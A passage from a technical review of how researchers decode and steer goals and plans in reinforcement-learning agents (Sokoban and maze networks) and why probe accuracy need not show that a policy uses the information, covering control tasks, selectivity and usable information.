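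Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent might instead store its plan as a sequence of future actions. They trained probes on a layer's entire cell state, with 10,240 parameters each, to predict the action from 1 to 10 steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent's plan seems to be organised by place rather than time, so someone who reads it can see where each box should go without knowing which one the agent will push first.

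### The plan changes before the first move

Since the network computes in ticks, the researchers could watch the decoded plan develop. In 1,000 episodes, they made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. They applied the one-square probes after each tick. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both kinds of label at every layer. The decoded arrows came closer to what the agent eventually did, even though nothing on the board had moved.

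In the examples the team drew, several routes grew at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Sometimes a short, unworkable route appeared first and was then replaced by a longer one that worked.

Specially built levels show why it matters when the plan is read. The agent starts beside a box, which is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto that target earns an immediate point but blocks the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor without extra time, but it needed three steps of standing still to do as well with a 14-square corridor. In the long corridors, the decoded path started at the far end and grew back towards the entrance, and the plan for the first box changed once the path reached it. An overseer who read the plan after the first few ticks would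 have seen the mistaken push, which the agent would have made without the extra time, but not the plan it settled on after waiting.

Another test removed a wall during the episode to open a shorter route. The decoded plan switched to the new route in some levels but kept the old one in others. A probe that computed the best route from the board would have switched every time, so the failures to switch suggest that the probe was reading something about the agent. These few examples don't establish how often the plan switches.

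The researchers also compared the plans with the agent's performance every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The plans became easier to decode during the same period in which the agent began to benefit from extra time. This fits the idea that the agent uses these plans, but many things improve together early in training, so the researchers also intervened on the plans directly.

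### Changing the plan

A one-square probe has a list of 32 weights for each class, which points in a direction in the cell state. Bush and colleagues added this list to the activations:

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w_k,

where g(x, y) is the cell state at square (x, y) and w_k is the probe's vector for class k. If the agent uses the information that the probe reads, adding the vector for "right" at a square should make it act as though its plan went right from there.

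The researchers drew 25 levels of each of two types, then rotated and reflected them to make 200 of each. In the agent-route levels, the agent can take a short or a long path to the area with the boxes. In the box-route levels, three boxes are next to targets and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. The agent normally chooses the short route. To make it choose the long one, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

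The comparison vectors came from probes with random weights and were scaled to a similar length. The table gives the mean success rate over five trained and five random probes, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Layer | Agent route, trained | Agent route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
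| 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

The trained vectors did better everywhere. In the examples shown, the decoded plan also changed beyond the edited squares to follow the long route, so the network seems to have built a new plan around the edit.

Random vectors carry no information about routes, yet they sent the agent the long way in about 30% of levels in five of the six comparisons. This is probably because the levels offer only two ways to succeed, so anything that makes the short route unusable leaves the long one. The researchers added a vector to every square of the short route at every step. Even without meaning "never", a random vector might resemble whatever the network uses to mark a wall, or just interfere with the extension of the plan across those squares. When the researchers left the short route alone and added only direction vectors, success fell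 much more for the agent's route than for the box's, which suggests that the agent-route interventions work largely by blocking a path.

The random results probably vary so much because each random probe supplied the same vectors for all 200 levels. A vector that blocks the short route in one level tends to block it in others, so a probe can succeed almost everywhere or almost nowhere. For the agent's route at layer 3, for example, success rates of 95, 25, 10, 5 and 4% would give a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 38.5, close to the reported figures. One of the five random probes may therefore have worked about as well as the trained ones.

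Each comparison uses only five random probes. The evidence is strong for the box's route at layer 3 (80.6% against 4.1%) but weaker at layer 1, where the trained result is less than two standard deviations above the random mean.

A further experiment is harder to explain as mere blocking, because the agent had to do better than usual. It solved none of 200 more corridor levels without extra time. Adding a direction vector for the agent's path into the corridor, or for moving the first box out of the way, allowed it to solve levels that it otherwise failed. The effect again depended on the layer. At layer 2 the agent-path vectors worked well, but the box vectors did no better than random ones, even though the one-square probe had read the box's direction most accurately at that layer (macro F1 of 0.93). Changing a plan may therefore work better at a layer other than the one where a probe reads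 it most accurately.

### A similar network, with much weaker steering

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC network with 1.29 million parameters. They used similar direction labels and added two more, for the next box the agent will move and the next target it will fill, which are closer to the everyday idea of a goal. They excluded the first five steps of each episode from the training data because the plan is still forming then.

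When they added a fixed multiple of a probe's vector, this agent started choosing random actions. They therefore used the smallest change that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p),

where h is the original activations and p the probe's vector. If the score h · p is already above α, nothing changes. They then measured how often the agent did what the edited plan called for, in ordinary levels.

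| Probe predicts | F1 | Agent complied, average | Agent complied, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move from a square | 0.86 | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent does not make pushes that would obviously trap a box. For the box directions, the researchers therefore tried all three alternatives to the agent's actual choice and, in the best-case column, counted a success if any of them worked.

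The 7.1% for the agent's own direction and the 90–99% that Bush and colleagues report come from tests that are hardly comparable. Bush and colleagues used levels with two workable paths and discouraged the agent from taking one of them. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent change direction in a particular way wherever it was. In a simple level with one box and two equally good paths for the agent, they could make it commit to either path by editing only the first step. Their explanation is that the network relies mainly on the boxes' planned routes, and uses the agent's planned path when those routes don't determine what to do.

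Even successful edits to the agent's stored plan did not always last. In a nearly empty level, researchers imposed a roundabout box route for four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped, it switched to a route with fewer turns, because it could still compute a better plan from the board.

The agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level. Standing still instead has much the same effect, which suggests that circling gives the agent more time to compute. A probe for whether the agent was currently circling reached an F1 of only 0.31, compared with 0.13 for always answering "yes". Behaviour that is easy to observe may therefore be hard to decode from an agent's activations.

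### How the routes get there

In a later study of the same network, the group looked for the plan in individual channels, without probes. For *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, presented at ICLR in 2026, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network's three layers by hand. They identified 59 as path channels, including 20 for the movement of boxes and 10 for the agent. A "box right" channel, for example, is strongly active at the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

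The weights show how a route forms. To move a box from column 2 of an open row to a target in column 6, the agent has to push it right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. Filters that detect boxes activate the "box right" channel at column 2, and filters that detect targets activate it at column 5. Filters called plan extension kernels spread the activation one square at a time, forwards from 2 to 3 and backwards from 5 to 4, until the two parts meet. Other kernels continue a route round a corner, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to turn only where it can't go straight.

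Where a route meets a wall, the network produces negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two routes from a box remain, the channels for different directions inhibit each other, and only the stronger route stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between two competing directions in a test level, both routes stayed active.

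The labels used by Bush and colleagues record only the next push from a square, but the path channels also store later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the later push in separate long-term channels, then transfers it to the short-term channels once the first box has passed.

To test whether the network needs this memory, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, while still letting them respond to the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than that, the researchers also erased a random 37 of them, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

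The researchers then edited the channels to make the agent take a different action, using 10,000 recorded moves. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, against 82.5% for edits with a box probe. For the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also putting weight on channels that are merely correlated with the plan. Training a probe puts weight on any channel that helps the prediction, whether or not the policy uses it.

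The account is incomplete, since 21 channels have no clear interpretation, and it relies on labels that people assigned by inspection. But the researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other trained networks, using a simple automatic method to assign the labels. Understanding the kernels also let them extend the agent's abilities. When they made the path extension kernels 1.4 times stronger, an agent trained only on 10×10 boards solved a 40×40 level.

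In Sokoban, an observer can read the intended outcome mainly as a route, by following the arrows from a box to the target it is heading for. The probe that predicted the next target directly, one square at a time, did much worse, perhaps because it also had to predict the order in which the agent would fill the targets.

### Subgoals that nobody labelled

The Sokoban networks learned by acting and receiving rewards. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* studies a transformer that instead learned to predict the recorded behaviour of other agents, without labels for their subgoals. The grid-world recordings contain four subgoals, each a pair of coloured squares to visit in turn.

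Linear probes identified the current subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards, compared with about 25% for guessing. An accuracy of 50% is better than it may sound, because at the start of a recording even a perfect observer could not be sure where the agent was going. The probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the agent's movements revealed more about it.

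The researchers then tested whether they could steer the network towards a subgoal. For each one they trained a controller, a table U that changes the activations e at one layer:

e ← e + Ue.

They kept the original network frozen and trained the controllers on recordings labelled with subgoals. Switching the controllers on in the right order produced a high success rate on tasks that were longer than the training tasks and combined the subgoals in new orders. In the grid world, for example, the training tasks had six colours to visit and the test task had twelve. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still decode the subgoal well in later layers. Like the maze networks, this one may already have selected a move by those later layers.

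For a second method, the team trained another network to generate controllers from the recordings alone, without subgoal labels. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot, collecting the internal codes that were active when the robot reached a given colour and inserting them in new situations. Inserting a code partway through an episode influenced where the robot went, but most attempts still failed. The rate of reaching the chosen colour rose from 23% to 36%, and from 10% to 24% for a pair of colours that never followed each other in the training data.

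Both methods changed behaviour through separately trained controllers. A controller trained to produce the right actions can succeed through any change to the activations that produces them, including one unrelated to what the probe reads. The researchers did not steer with the probes' own directions, so their results don't show whether the network chooses its actions using the subgoal information that the probes found.

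## Why can a goal be decodable and yet unused by the policy?

A probe's score and an agent's actions depend on different parts of the network. Call the layers up to the probed one f and the layers after it q. For an observation o,

h = f(o) and π = q(h),

where h is the list of activations and π the action probabilities. To train a probe for the cheese's position, a researcher needs only activations and positions, so the score depends on f and on the choice of mazes. Whether the policy uses the position depends on q. We could replace q with different layers, run the network on the same images, and get exactly the same probe score from a mouse that behaves completely differently.

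### A mouse with two activations

Suppose the last layer before the output holds only two numbers, h = (g, s), and the mouse is at a fork. The goal coordinate g is +1 if the cheese is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The cue s is +1 if the right branch leads to the top-right corner and −1 if the left branch does. The policy multiplies h by a table of weights U to get the logits, ℓ = Uh. Let the "left" row of U be (0, −2) and the "right" row (0, 2), so that

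ℓ_left = 0·g − 2·s and ℓ_right = 0·g + 2·s.

| Cheese, corner | h = (g, s) | Logits (left, right) | Probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | (1, 1) | (−2, 2) | 0.98 |
| left, right | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | 0.98 |
| right, left | (1, −1) | (2, −2) | 0.02 |
| left, left | (−1, −1) | (2, −2) | 0.02 |

A linear probe with weights (1, 0) decodes g correctly every time. But U's column for g contains only zeros, so changing g alone never alters the action probabilities. This mouse goes to the corner. Swapping the two columns of U would send it to the cheese without changing the probe's accuracy.

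Real layers can hold far more unused information. With 256 activations and 15 actions, U has 15 rows, so at least 241 independent directions in the activations have no effect on the logits. A probe can read any of them. At an earlier layer, however, one zero column does not guarantee that g is unused, because g can reach the action by several paths. In a recurrent network, g can also affect a later move through the memory.

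### When the probe reads a cue instead

A probe can also seem to find g in a layer that doesn't contain it. Suppose the first activation is replaced with random noise, and the cheese and the corner are on the same side in 90% of the mazes. A probe with weights (0, 1) then predicts the cheese's side with 90% accuracy, even though it uses only the corner's side. It is wrong in every maze where the two are on opposite sides.

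If the layer holds a noisy copy of g, the probe will combine that copy with the cue. With noise of variance 1 and the same 90% agreement, the least-squares weights are 0.26 for the noisy goal coordinate and 0.59 for the cue. The cue gets more weight because it is less noisy.

A probe for g can put weight on a correlated feature even when the activations contain a perfect copy of g. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for cases where the property's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough on linearly separable data.

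For example, let the activations be (g, g) when the cheese and the corner are on the same side, and (3g, −g) when they are on opposite sides. Two probes classify every maze correctly, one with weights of (1, 0) and a margin of 1, and the other with weights of (0.71, 0.71) and a margin of 1.41. The max-margin probe therefore weights the cue as heavily as the goal. If a researcher changed the activations along that probe's direction, the corner-seeking mouse would respond, but only because the edit also changed s.

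*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot policies, names these distinctions. A property is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new data similar to the training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after researchers alter the parts of the input that the property depends on. It is steerable if the model also uses the signal to make decisions. The probe that reads only the corner fails the test for strong decodability because its output stays the same when we move the cheese to the other branch. The probe that reads g in the two-activation mouse passes that test, even though changing g would not steer the mouse.

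### How unused information gets there

Residual connections can carry information from the input to the end of the network without any layer using it. If block k adds F_k to the activations, then

h_last = h_0 + F_1 + F_2 + … + F_last.

If no block adds anything along a direction w, then w · h_last = w · h_0, so a probe along w that can decode the cheese's location from h_0 can decode it equally well from h_last.

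A goal may be decodable because an output other than the policy uses it. Many agents have a value head, which estimates future reward, on the same layers as the policy. A mouse that follows the left-hand wall of a maze doesn't need the cheese's position to choose its moves, but its value head uses that position to predict how soon the reward will come. A probe on the shared layers could then decode the cheese's position because of the value head alone.

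Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. An ideal representation for the policy needs only two states, "accept" and "reject". The value also depends on how many parts are left to inspect, which doesn't affect the right action. When they gave the policy and the value estimate separate networks in Procgen games, the value network's activations held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared layer did, and the policy network's held 20% less.

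Even when the networks were separate, the policy network's activations still contained value information, 37% more than the shared layer's, although the policy network had no value output. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the observations the agent collected. The separate value network influenced training so that the agent visited situations that revealed more about future reward, and the policy network retained about the same fraction of that information as before.

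Researchers sometimes train an agent to produce an output besides its actions. In *Privileged Information Dropout in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a linear classifier identified an agent's position from its memory 94.8% of the time when the agent had also learned to reconstruct the full state of its environment, and 90.1% of the time when it had not.

Information can also be decodable from activations that no later layer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. These networks keep a separate list of activations for each patch of the image, plus one list from which they produce the answer. In the final layers, a linear probe could accurately decode the count from the patches that contained objects, but replacing those patches' activations had little effect on the answer. The networks no longer seemed to move information from the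 patches into the answer list. In the middle layers, the object patches influenced the answer, although the count was only weakly decodable from them.

Information in an agent's memory can also go unused because the episode has ended. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, researchers gave an agent's final memory to a second agent, which had to make the same journey. The second agent scored 85.0% for path efficiency, against 62.9% for the first. The final memory clearly contained useful information about the layout, but the first agent had no moves left in which to use it, though it may have used the same information earlier.

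The last possibility is that a label taken from behaviour follows from an action the network has already chosen. Suppose the left branch leads to a gem and the right branch to the cheese. The two-activation mouse picks a branch by looking for the corner, and its destination follows from that choice. A probe on the logits can then predict "gem" or "cheese" perfectly, although neither object affected the decision. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* reports "go left" and "go up" channels near the output that could support such a probe. Editing them would probably change where the mouse goes, because they are close to being the action itself.

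### A property that could not help

Training can also leave information in a network as a by-product. The clearest demonstration comes from language, where Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe does worse when the property it looks for could not have helped the network with its task. Their networks read two sentences and judged whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs came from MultiNLI, which has about 393,000 for training.

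They kept only the 69,652 pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help to tell the answers apart. They trained comparison networks on the same number of pairs drawn from the whole collection. They repeated the procedure with pairs in which every subject was singular, and again with pairs in which every object was singular.

They then froze the networks and trained probes on other sentences, in which the property did vary. The verbs or nouns that determined the label never appeared in both the probe's training set and its test set, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them. The probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units, and therefore not linear. These are its scores on a recurrent network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence:

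| Property | Initial word vectors | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | pretrained | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Subject number | pretrained | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| Object number | pretrained | 76.11% | 75.48% |
| Tense | random | 63.75% | 63.07% |
| Subject number | random | 68.50% | 69.12% |
| Object number | random | 63.89% | 63.77% |

Guessing would score 50%. The probe did almost equally well in both columns, so its accuracy doesn't indicate whether the property could have helped with the network's task. The constant-tense network learned its task at least as well as the comparison network, getting 65.08% of past-tense pairs right against 63.53%.

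The table also shows that much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. These are lists of numbers that an earlier training task assigned to each word, and they already reflect differences such as that between "walks" and "walked". When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the tense score fell by almost 20 percentage points. A probe on a network with pretrained parts therefore partly measures the earlier training. The same would apply to an agent built from a pretrained language or vision model.

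The experiment has two weaknesses. Its automatic tense labels agreed with the standard ones only 89% of the time, so it probably included some present-tense sentences by mistake. The comparison networks may also not have used tense, in which case we would expect equal scores anyway.

The synthetic experiment by Ravichander and colleagues avoids both problems. The network's task was to classify whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings, so the c carried no information about the answer. In one run, the network solved the task perfectly, and a classifier trained on its activations detected the c 90.3% of the time.

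The network was even trained to hide the c from a second classifier. That classifier's accuracy fell to about chance or below, but the network had not removed the information. A new classifier, trained afterwards on the frozen activations, still detected the c between 94.5% and 100% of the time.

### The same experiment with an agent

To repeat this with the mouse, we could put a gem in every training maze and train three groups of mice. The gem would always be on the same square for the first group, like the constant tense, and on a random square for the second, like the c. Its position wouldn't affect the reward in either group, but the third group would be rewarded for reaching it. We would then place gems at random in new mazes and train a probe on each mouse's activations to decode the gem's position. If the probes did equally well in all three groups, their scores would not be evidence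 that a mouse uses that information.

Colognese and Jozdien's corner network comes close to the first group, because the cheese was always in the corner during training. Unlike tense, the cheese was harder to decode in this network's middle and later layers than in those of the network trained with scattered cheese, so how well a probe works may depend partly on whether the policy needs the information.

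In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) ran an experiment with image classifiers that resembles the random gem. Their images showed shapes with various textures and colours, and each network learned to name only one of these features while the others varied independently. Training made the relevant feature easier to decode than in an untrained network, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The irrelevant features became harder to decode but could still be decoded with above-chance accuracy.

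### Does strong decodability suggest use after all?

A policy can ignore a goal that is easy to decode: the policy of the two-activation mouse could have read g easily, but it didn't. It is still reasonable to argue that a goal that is easy to decode, or that takes only a few activations to decode, is probably there because the policy uses it. Although f and q are separate in the formula, training shapes them together, since the signal that adjusts f passes through q. If a network has limited room, training should then favour the information that its later layers use and crowd out the rest. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar assumption in neuroscience, where linear decodability seems a decent heuristic for what a downstream system can easily read out.

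The training signal shows where this reply is strong and where it is weak. If L is the training loss, the signal that reaches the activations is

∂L/∂h = Uᵀ ∂L/∂ℓ.

Its entry for g is zero as long as U's column for g is zero, so the policy's training does nothing to preserve or remove g. That column has its own training signal, the average of g · ∂L/∂ℓ. If g would help the mouse choose better moves, this signal is usually not zero, and the policy starts to use g. The reply is therefore fairly strong when g is available and improves on everything the policy already uses. It is weak when another cue is good enough, because little error is left for g to correct.

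When two features predicted the answer equally well, Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured the one that was easier to decode before training. After training, the other feature was sometimes harder to decode than in an untrained network. Similarly, if the cheese is always in the corner during training, a mouse might come to rely on the cheese or the corner, whichever is easier to detect.

A goal g that the policy doesn't use can remain decodable even when the training method adds a pressure to discard unused information. Weight decay, for example, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If it multiplies the weights that produce g by 0.99999 each time, they keep 37% of their size after 100,000 steps. Without noise in the activations, a probe can still decode g perfectly by using a weight 2.7 times as large.

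Limited capacity has a clearer effect on whether unused information can be decoded. Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of their recurrent network from 10 to 600 units. Networks of all sizes compared first letters about equally well, but probes detected the irrelevant c less accurately in the smaller ones. The blind navigation agents also retained information selectively. A decoder that reconstructed an agent's earlier positions from its memory made larger errors for detours that looped back on themselves, which the agent did not need to remember to reach its target.

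Models of the brain give mixed evidence on whether irrelevant information disappears. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, showed monkeys moving coloured dots and a signal indicating whether to report the motion or the colour. They found no sign that the brain filtered out the irrelevant feature before it reached the area where the decision formed. A recurrent network they trained on the same task worked similarly, and the irrelevant feature had no effect on its choices. The network behaved like the two-activation mouse, except that the signal determined which column was zero.

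Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, found the opposite mechanism in networks trained on a task of this kind. In those networks, the signal suppressed responses to the irrelevant feature. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* offers a possible explanation for such differences, because its simulated networks represented irrelevant stimuli differently depending on how noisy the neurons were and how heavily their activity was penalized. An agent trained without noise or a penalty on its activations may be under little pressure to stop representing information it doesn't use.

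A higher probe score also doesn't reliably mean that a network uses the information more. In the object-counting networks, the count was easiest to decode from patches that no longer affected the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for the relation between a concept and its parent category. Probes could often recover the relation reasonably well from the language model Qwen3 14B, but the directions they found had only a weak effect on the words it predicted. In two smaller Llama models, the probe scores and the directions' effect on predictions were both relatively high.

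Decodability should be the strongest evidence of use when the information is missing from the current input, because the agent has to compute or remember it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* tests such a case. The agent and a random process add symbols to a string, and the agent earns a reward if the string ends in 101. The hidden state is how much of that pattern the string has completed. Linear probes decoded this state well, but the agent played far from optimally.

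The researcher then edited the activations along the decoded direction in five separately trained agents. The edits produced the action that the new state called for in 4–47% of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 4–7% for random edits of the same size. Three agents responded more than to random edits, and two did not. A failed edit doesn't prove that the state is unused, since the agent may hold a second copy elsewhere. The last three symbols determine this particular state, so a recurrent network might retain it without having learned to.

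Seven other agents were trained with an additional loss for predicting the hidden state. In these agents, the same kind of edit worked in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for random edits. The state was decodable because the network had learned to predict it for an output that played no part in choosing actions, but the policy had come to use the state as well.

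## What do control tasks and baselines rule out?

Suppose a probe reads the cheese's position correctly in 95% of new mazes. That score might be due to the labels, the size of the probe, the input, the network's training or the choice of mazes. In a control, researchers change one of these factors, keep the rest the same and compare the scores.

| Control | What changes | False conclusion it blocks |
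|---|---|---|
| Control task | Random labels replace the real ones | The layer encodes the target (the probe memorised its training data) |
| Smaller probe | The probe has fewer weights or inputs | The layer holds the target in a simple form (the probe worked it out) |
| Observation baseline | The probe reads the raw input | The network made the target readable (it was just as readable in the input) |
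| Untrained network | The weights are random | Training made the target readable (the architecture passes it on) |
| Network trained for another goal | The reward in training | Seeking this target made it readable (any training on mazes would) |
| Distractor object | The object the probe looks for | The network singles out its target (it encodes every object) |
| Unseen levels | The test mazes | The probe reads targets in general (it recognises particular mazes) |

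### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes on ELMo, a language network that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The probes predicted each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags such as "plural noun". A probe could do this partly by recognising the word and remembering its usual tag, and Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much a probe can memorise in this way.

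They built a second task from the same sentences. For every word in the vocabulary they drew a random tag, and they gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it counted as an adverb in all the training and test sentences, whatever its context. They drew common tags more often, so the overall mix stayed about the same. Then they trained a fresh probe on the same activations with the random tags, tested it on new sentences and calculated

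selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Each word's tag is random, so a probe has to memorise the tags one word at a time. At best, it correctly tags every test word that appeared in training and performs at chance on the rest.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
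| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with a large hidden layer beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its tiny advantage on the real task may come from memorising better. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, getting 71.2% of the random tags right. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it left the large probe's selectivity at 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

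Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its way to a good score, but it doesn't show that it did.

### What should an agent's random labels depend on?

Giving each maze square a random label is a poor control for a goal probe, though it is the obvious way to adapt Hewitt and Liang's control task. They could tie their labels to words because the same words recur in new sentences, and the squares that hold the cheese likewise recur in new mazes.

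Suppose the cheese can be on any square of a 16×16 grid, and a probe has to predict which quarter of the grid contains it. We train the probe on 800 mazes and test it on 200 others. For the control task, we randomly assign each square one of four labels. Suppose also that two layers both encode the cheese's position perfectly. One layer contains its two coordinates. The other has 256 activations, one per square, with a 1 for the cheese's square and 0 for the rest.

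| Layer | Real quarters | Labels tied to squares | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates | 100% | about 30% | about 70 |
| One activation per square | 97% | 97% | 0 |

If a layer encodes the goal as coordinates, a linear probe can only divide the grid into a few regions with straight edges, so it can barely fit random labels. If a layer has one activation per square, the probe can learn a separate label for each square in the training data. About 96% of the test squares also occur in the training mazes, and guessing on the rest brings the score to 97%. The second layer therefore gets a selectivity of zero even though it encodes the goal perfectly. Control labels assigned by square thus test how a layer encodes the goal more than whether it does.

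The alternative is to assign each maze one of the four labels at random and keep that label for all of the maze's steps, just as the cheese's real quarter stays the same. Two mazes with cheese on the same square usually have different labels, so a probe can no longer rely on the cheese's position and can learn the labels only by recognising the mazes.

However, on 200 new mazes a probe of any size will score about 25% on this task, because nothing it learned in training applies to them. Measuring memorisation requires training on some steps of each maze and testing on other steps of the same mazes. With that split, a full-image probe on 32,768 activations could probably reach nearly 100% on the control task. If its score on the real task came from the same kind of split, that score would be worthless as evidence. A real score of 95% on new mazes would still be evidence, because memorised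 labels don't help there. The maze-tied control is most useful when a researcher has too few levels to set some aside for testing.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns each question in a visual test a random control answer from A to D and trains a probe to predict it. The probes for the real answer reached a selectivity above 25 points at one position in the network and below 10 at another. But if the test questions are new to the probe, the control score can only be around 25%, so selectivity is just accuracy minus about 25 points.

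Labels that change during an episode, such as the Sokoban agent's next push, need a control whose labels change in the same way. *Refit the Probe* (2026) creates one by shuffling complete label histories between sequences. On its parity task, where guessing scores 50%, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

Researchers can design a control to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from a language model's written reasoning and inserted them into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. Their probe predicted whether the insertion would produce the right answer. Insertions from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might rely only on position. To test this, they shuffled the real labels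 among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.552 with the shuffled labels and 0.836 with the real ones, so position explains little of the score. Similarly, in a game where agents collect wood early and iron late, a probe for the next target might rely on the step number. Shuffling the target labels among activations from the same step would show how much the step number contributes.

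Random labels can expose memorising but not a correlated cue, so high selectivity doesn't prove that a layer encodes the property being probed. In the earlier example, the layer held only the corner's side, and the cheese was on the same side in 90% of mazes. A probe for the cheese would score 90% on new mazes and 50% on random labels tied to the maze, for a selectivity of 40 points, although the layer has no separate information about the cheese. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as the standard check, and goes too far in taking a high value to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

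### Small probes or the best possible ones?

Restricting the probe guards against a different mistake, crediting the layer with computation that the probe did. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* reports that a linear classifier on 3,072 numbers from an agent's memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had led to a collision, although the agent had no collision sensor. With only the ten most heavily weighted numbers, the accuracy was still 96%. A linear classifier can compute very little from ten numbers, so the memory must hold this signal in a fairly simple form.

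Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much information a representation R contains about a property T, every probe gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's cross-entropy).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing R, and I(T; R), the mutual information, is how much R could reduce that uncertainty. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy, which tightens the bound, so the researcher should always choose the best probe available, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between the representation encoding a property and the probe learning to predict that property from it.

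They also object to the control task itself. Its ideal solution is a look-up table with no trained weights, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because knowing a language involves remembering a great many words.

They accept that, by their argument, a perfect probe would teach us about the language and nothing about the network. A language network normally gives different sentences different activations, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its activations, which therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. When they trained deep probes in eleven languages, only five showed a gain in information about parts of speech from using the network BERT instead of word vectors that ignore context. In English the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. In Basque it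 was −0.06 bits, which is impossible in theory and reflects imperfect probes. They conclude that the field should try to define how easy information is to extract.

### Usable information

When Nora Belrose pointed out that Colognese and Jozdien's probe scores could not measure mutual information, the reason was a theorem called the data processing inequality. If a layer computes its activations h from the image o, then for any property c,

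I(h; c) ≤ I(o; c).

If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 256 squares, the image contains log₂ 256 = 8 bits of information about the cheese's position. No layer can contain more, and an untrained layer may well contain all 8. Mutual information therefore can't explain why a probe does better on one layer than on the layer before it. Belrose suggested that probes measure "usable" information instead.

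Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined this quantity. Choose a set V of predictors that an observer may use, for example all linear classifiers. The observer's remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in V can achieve:

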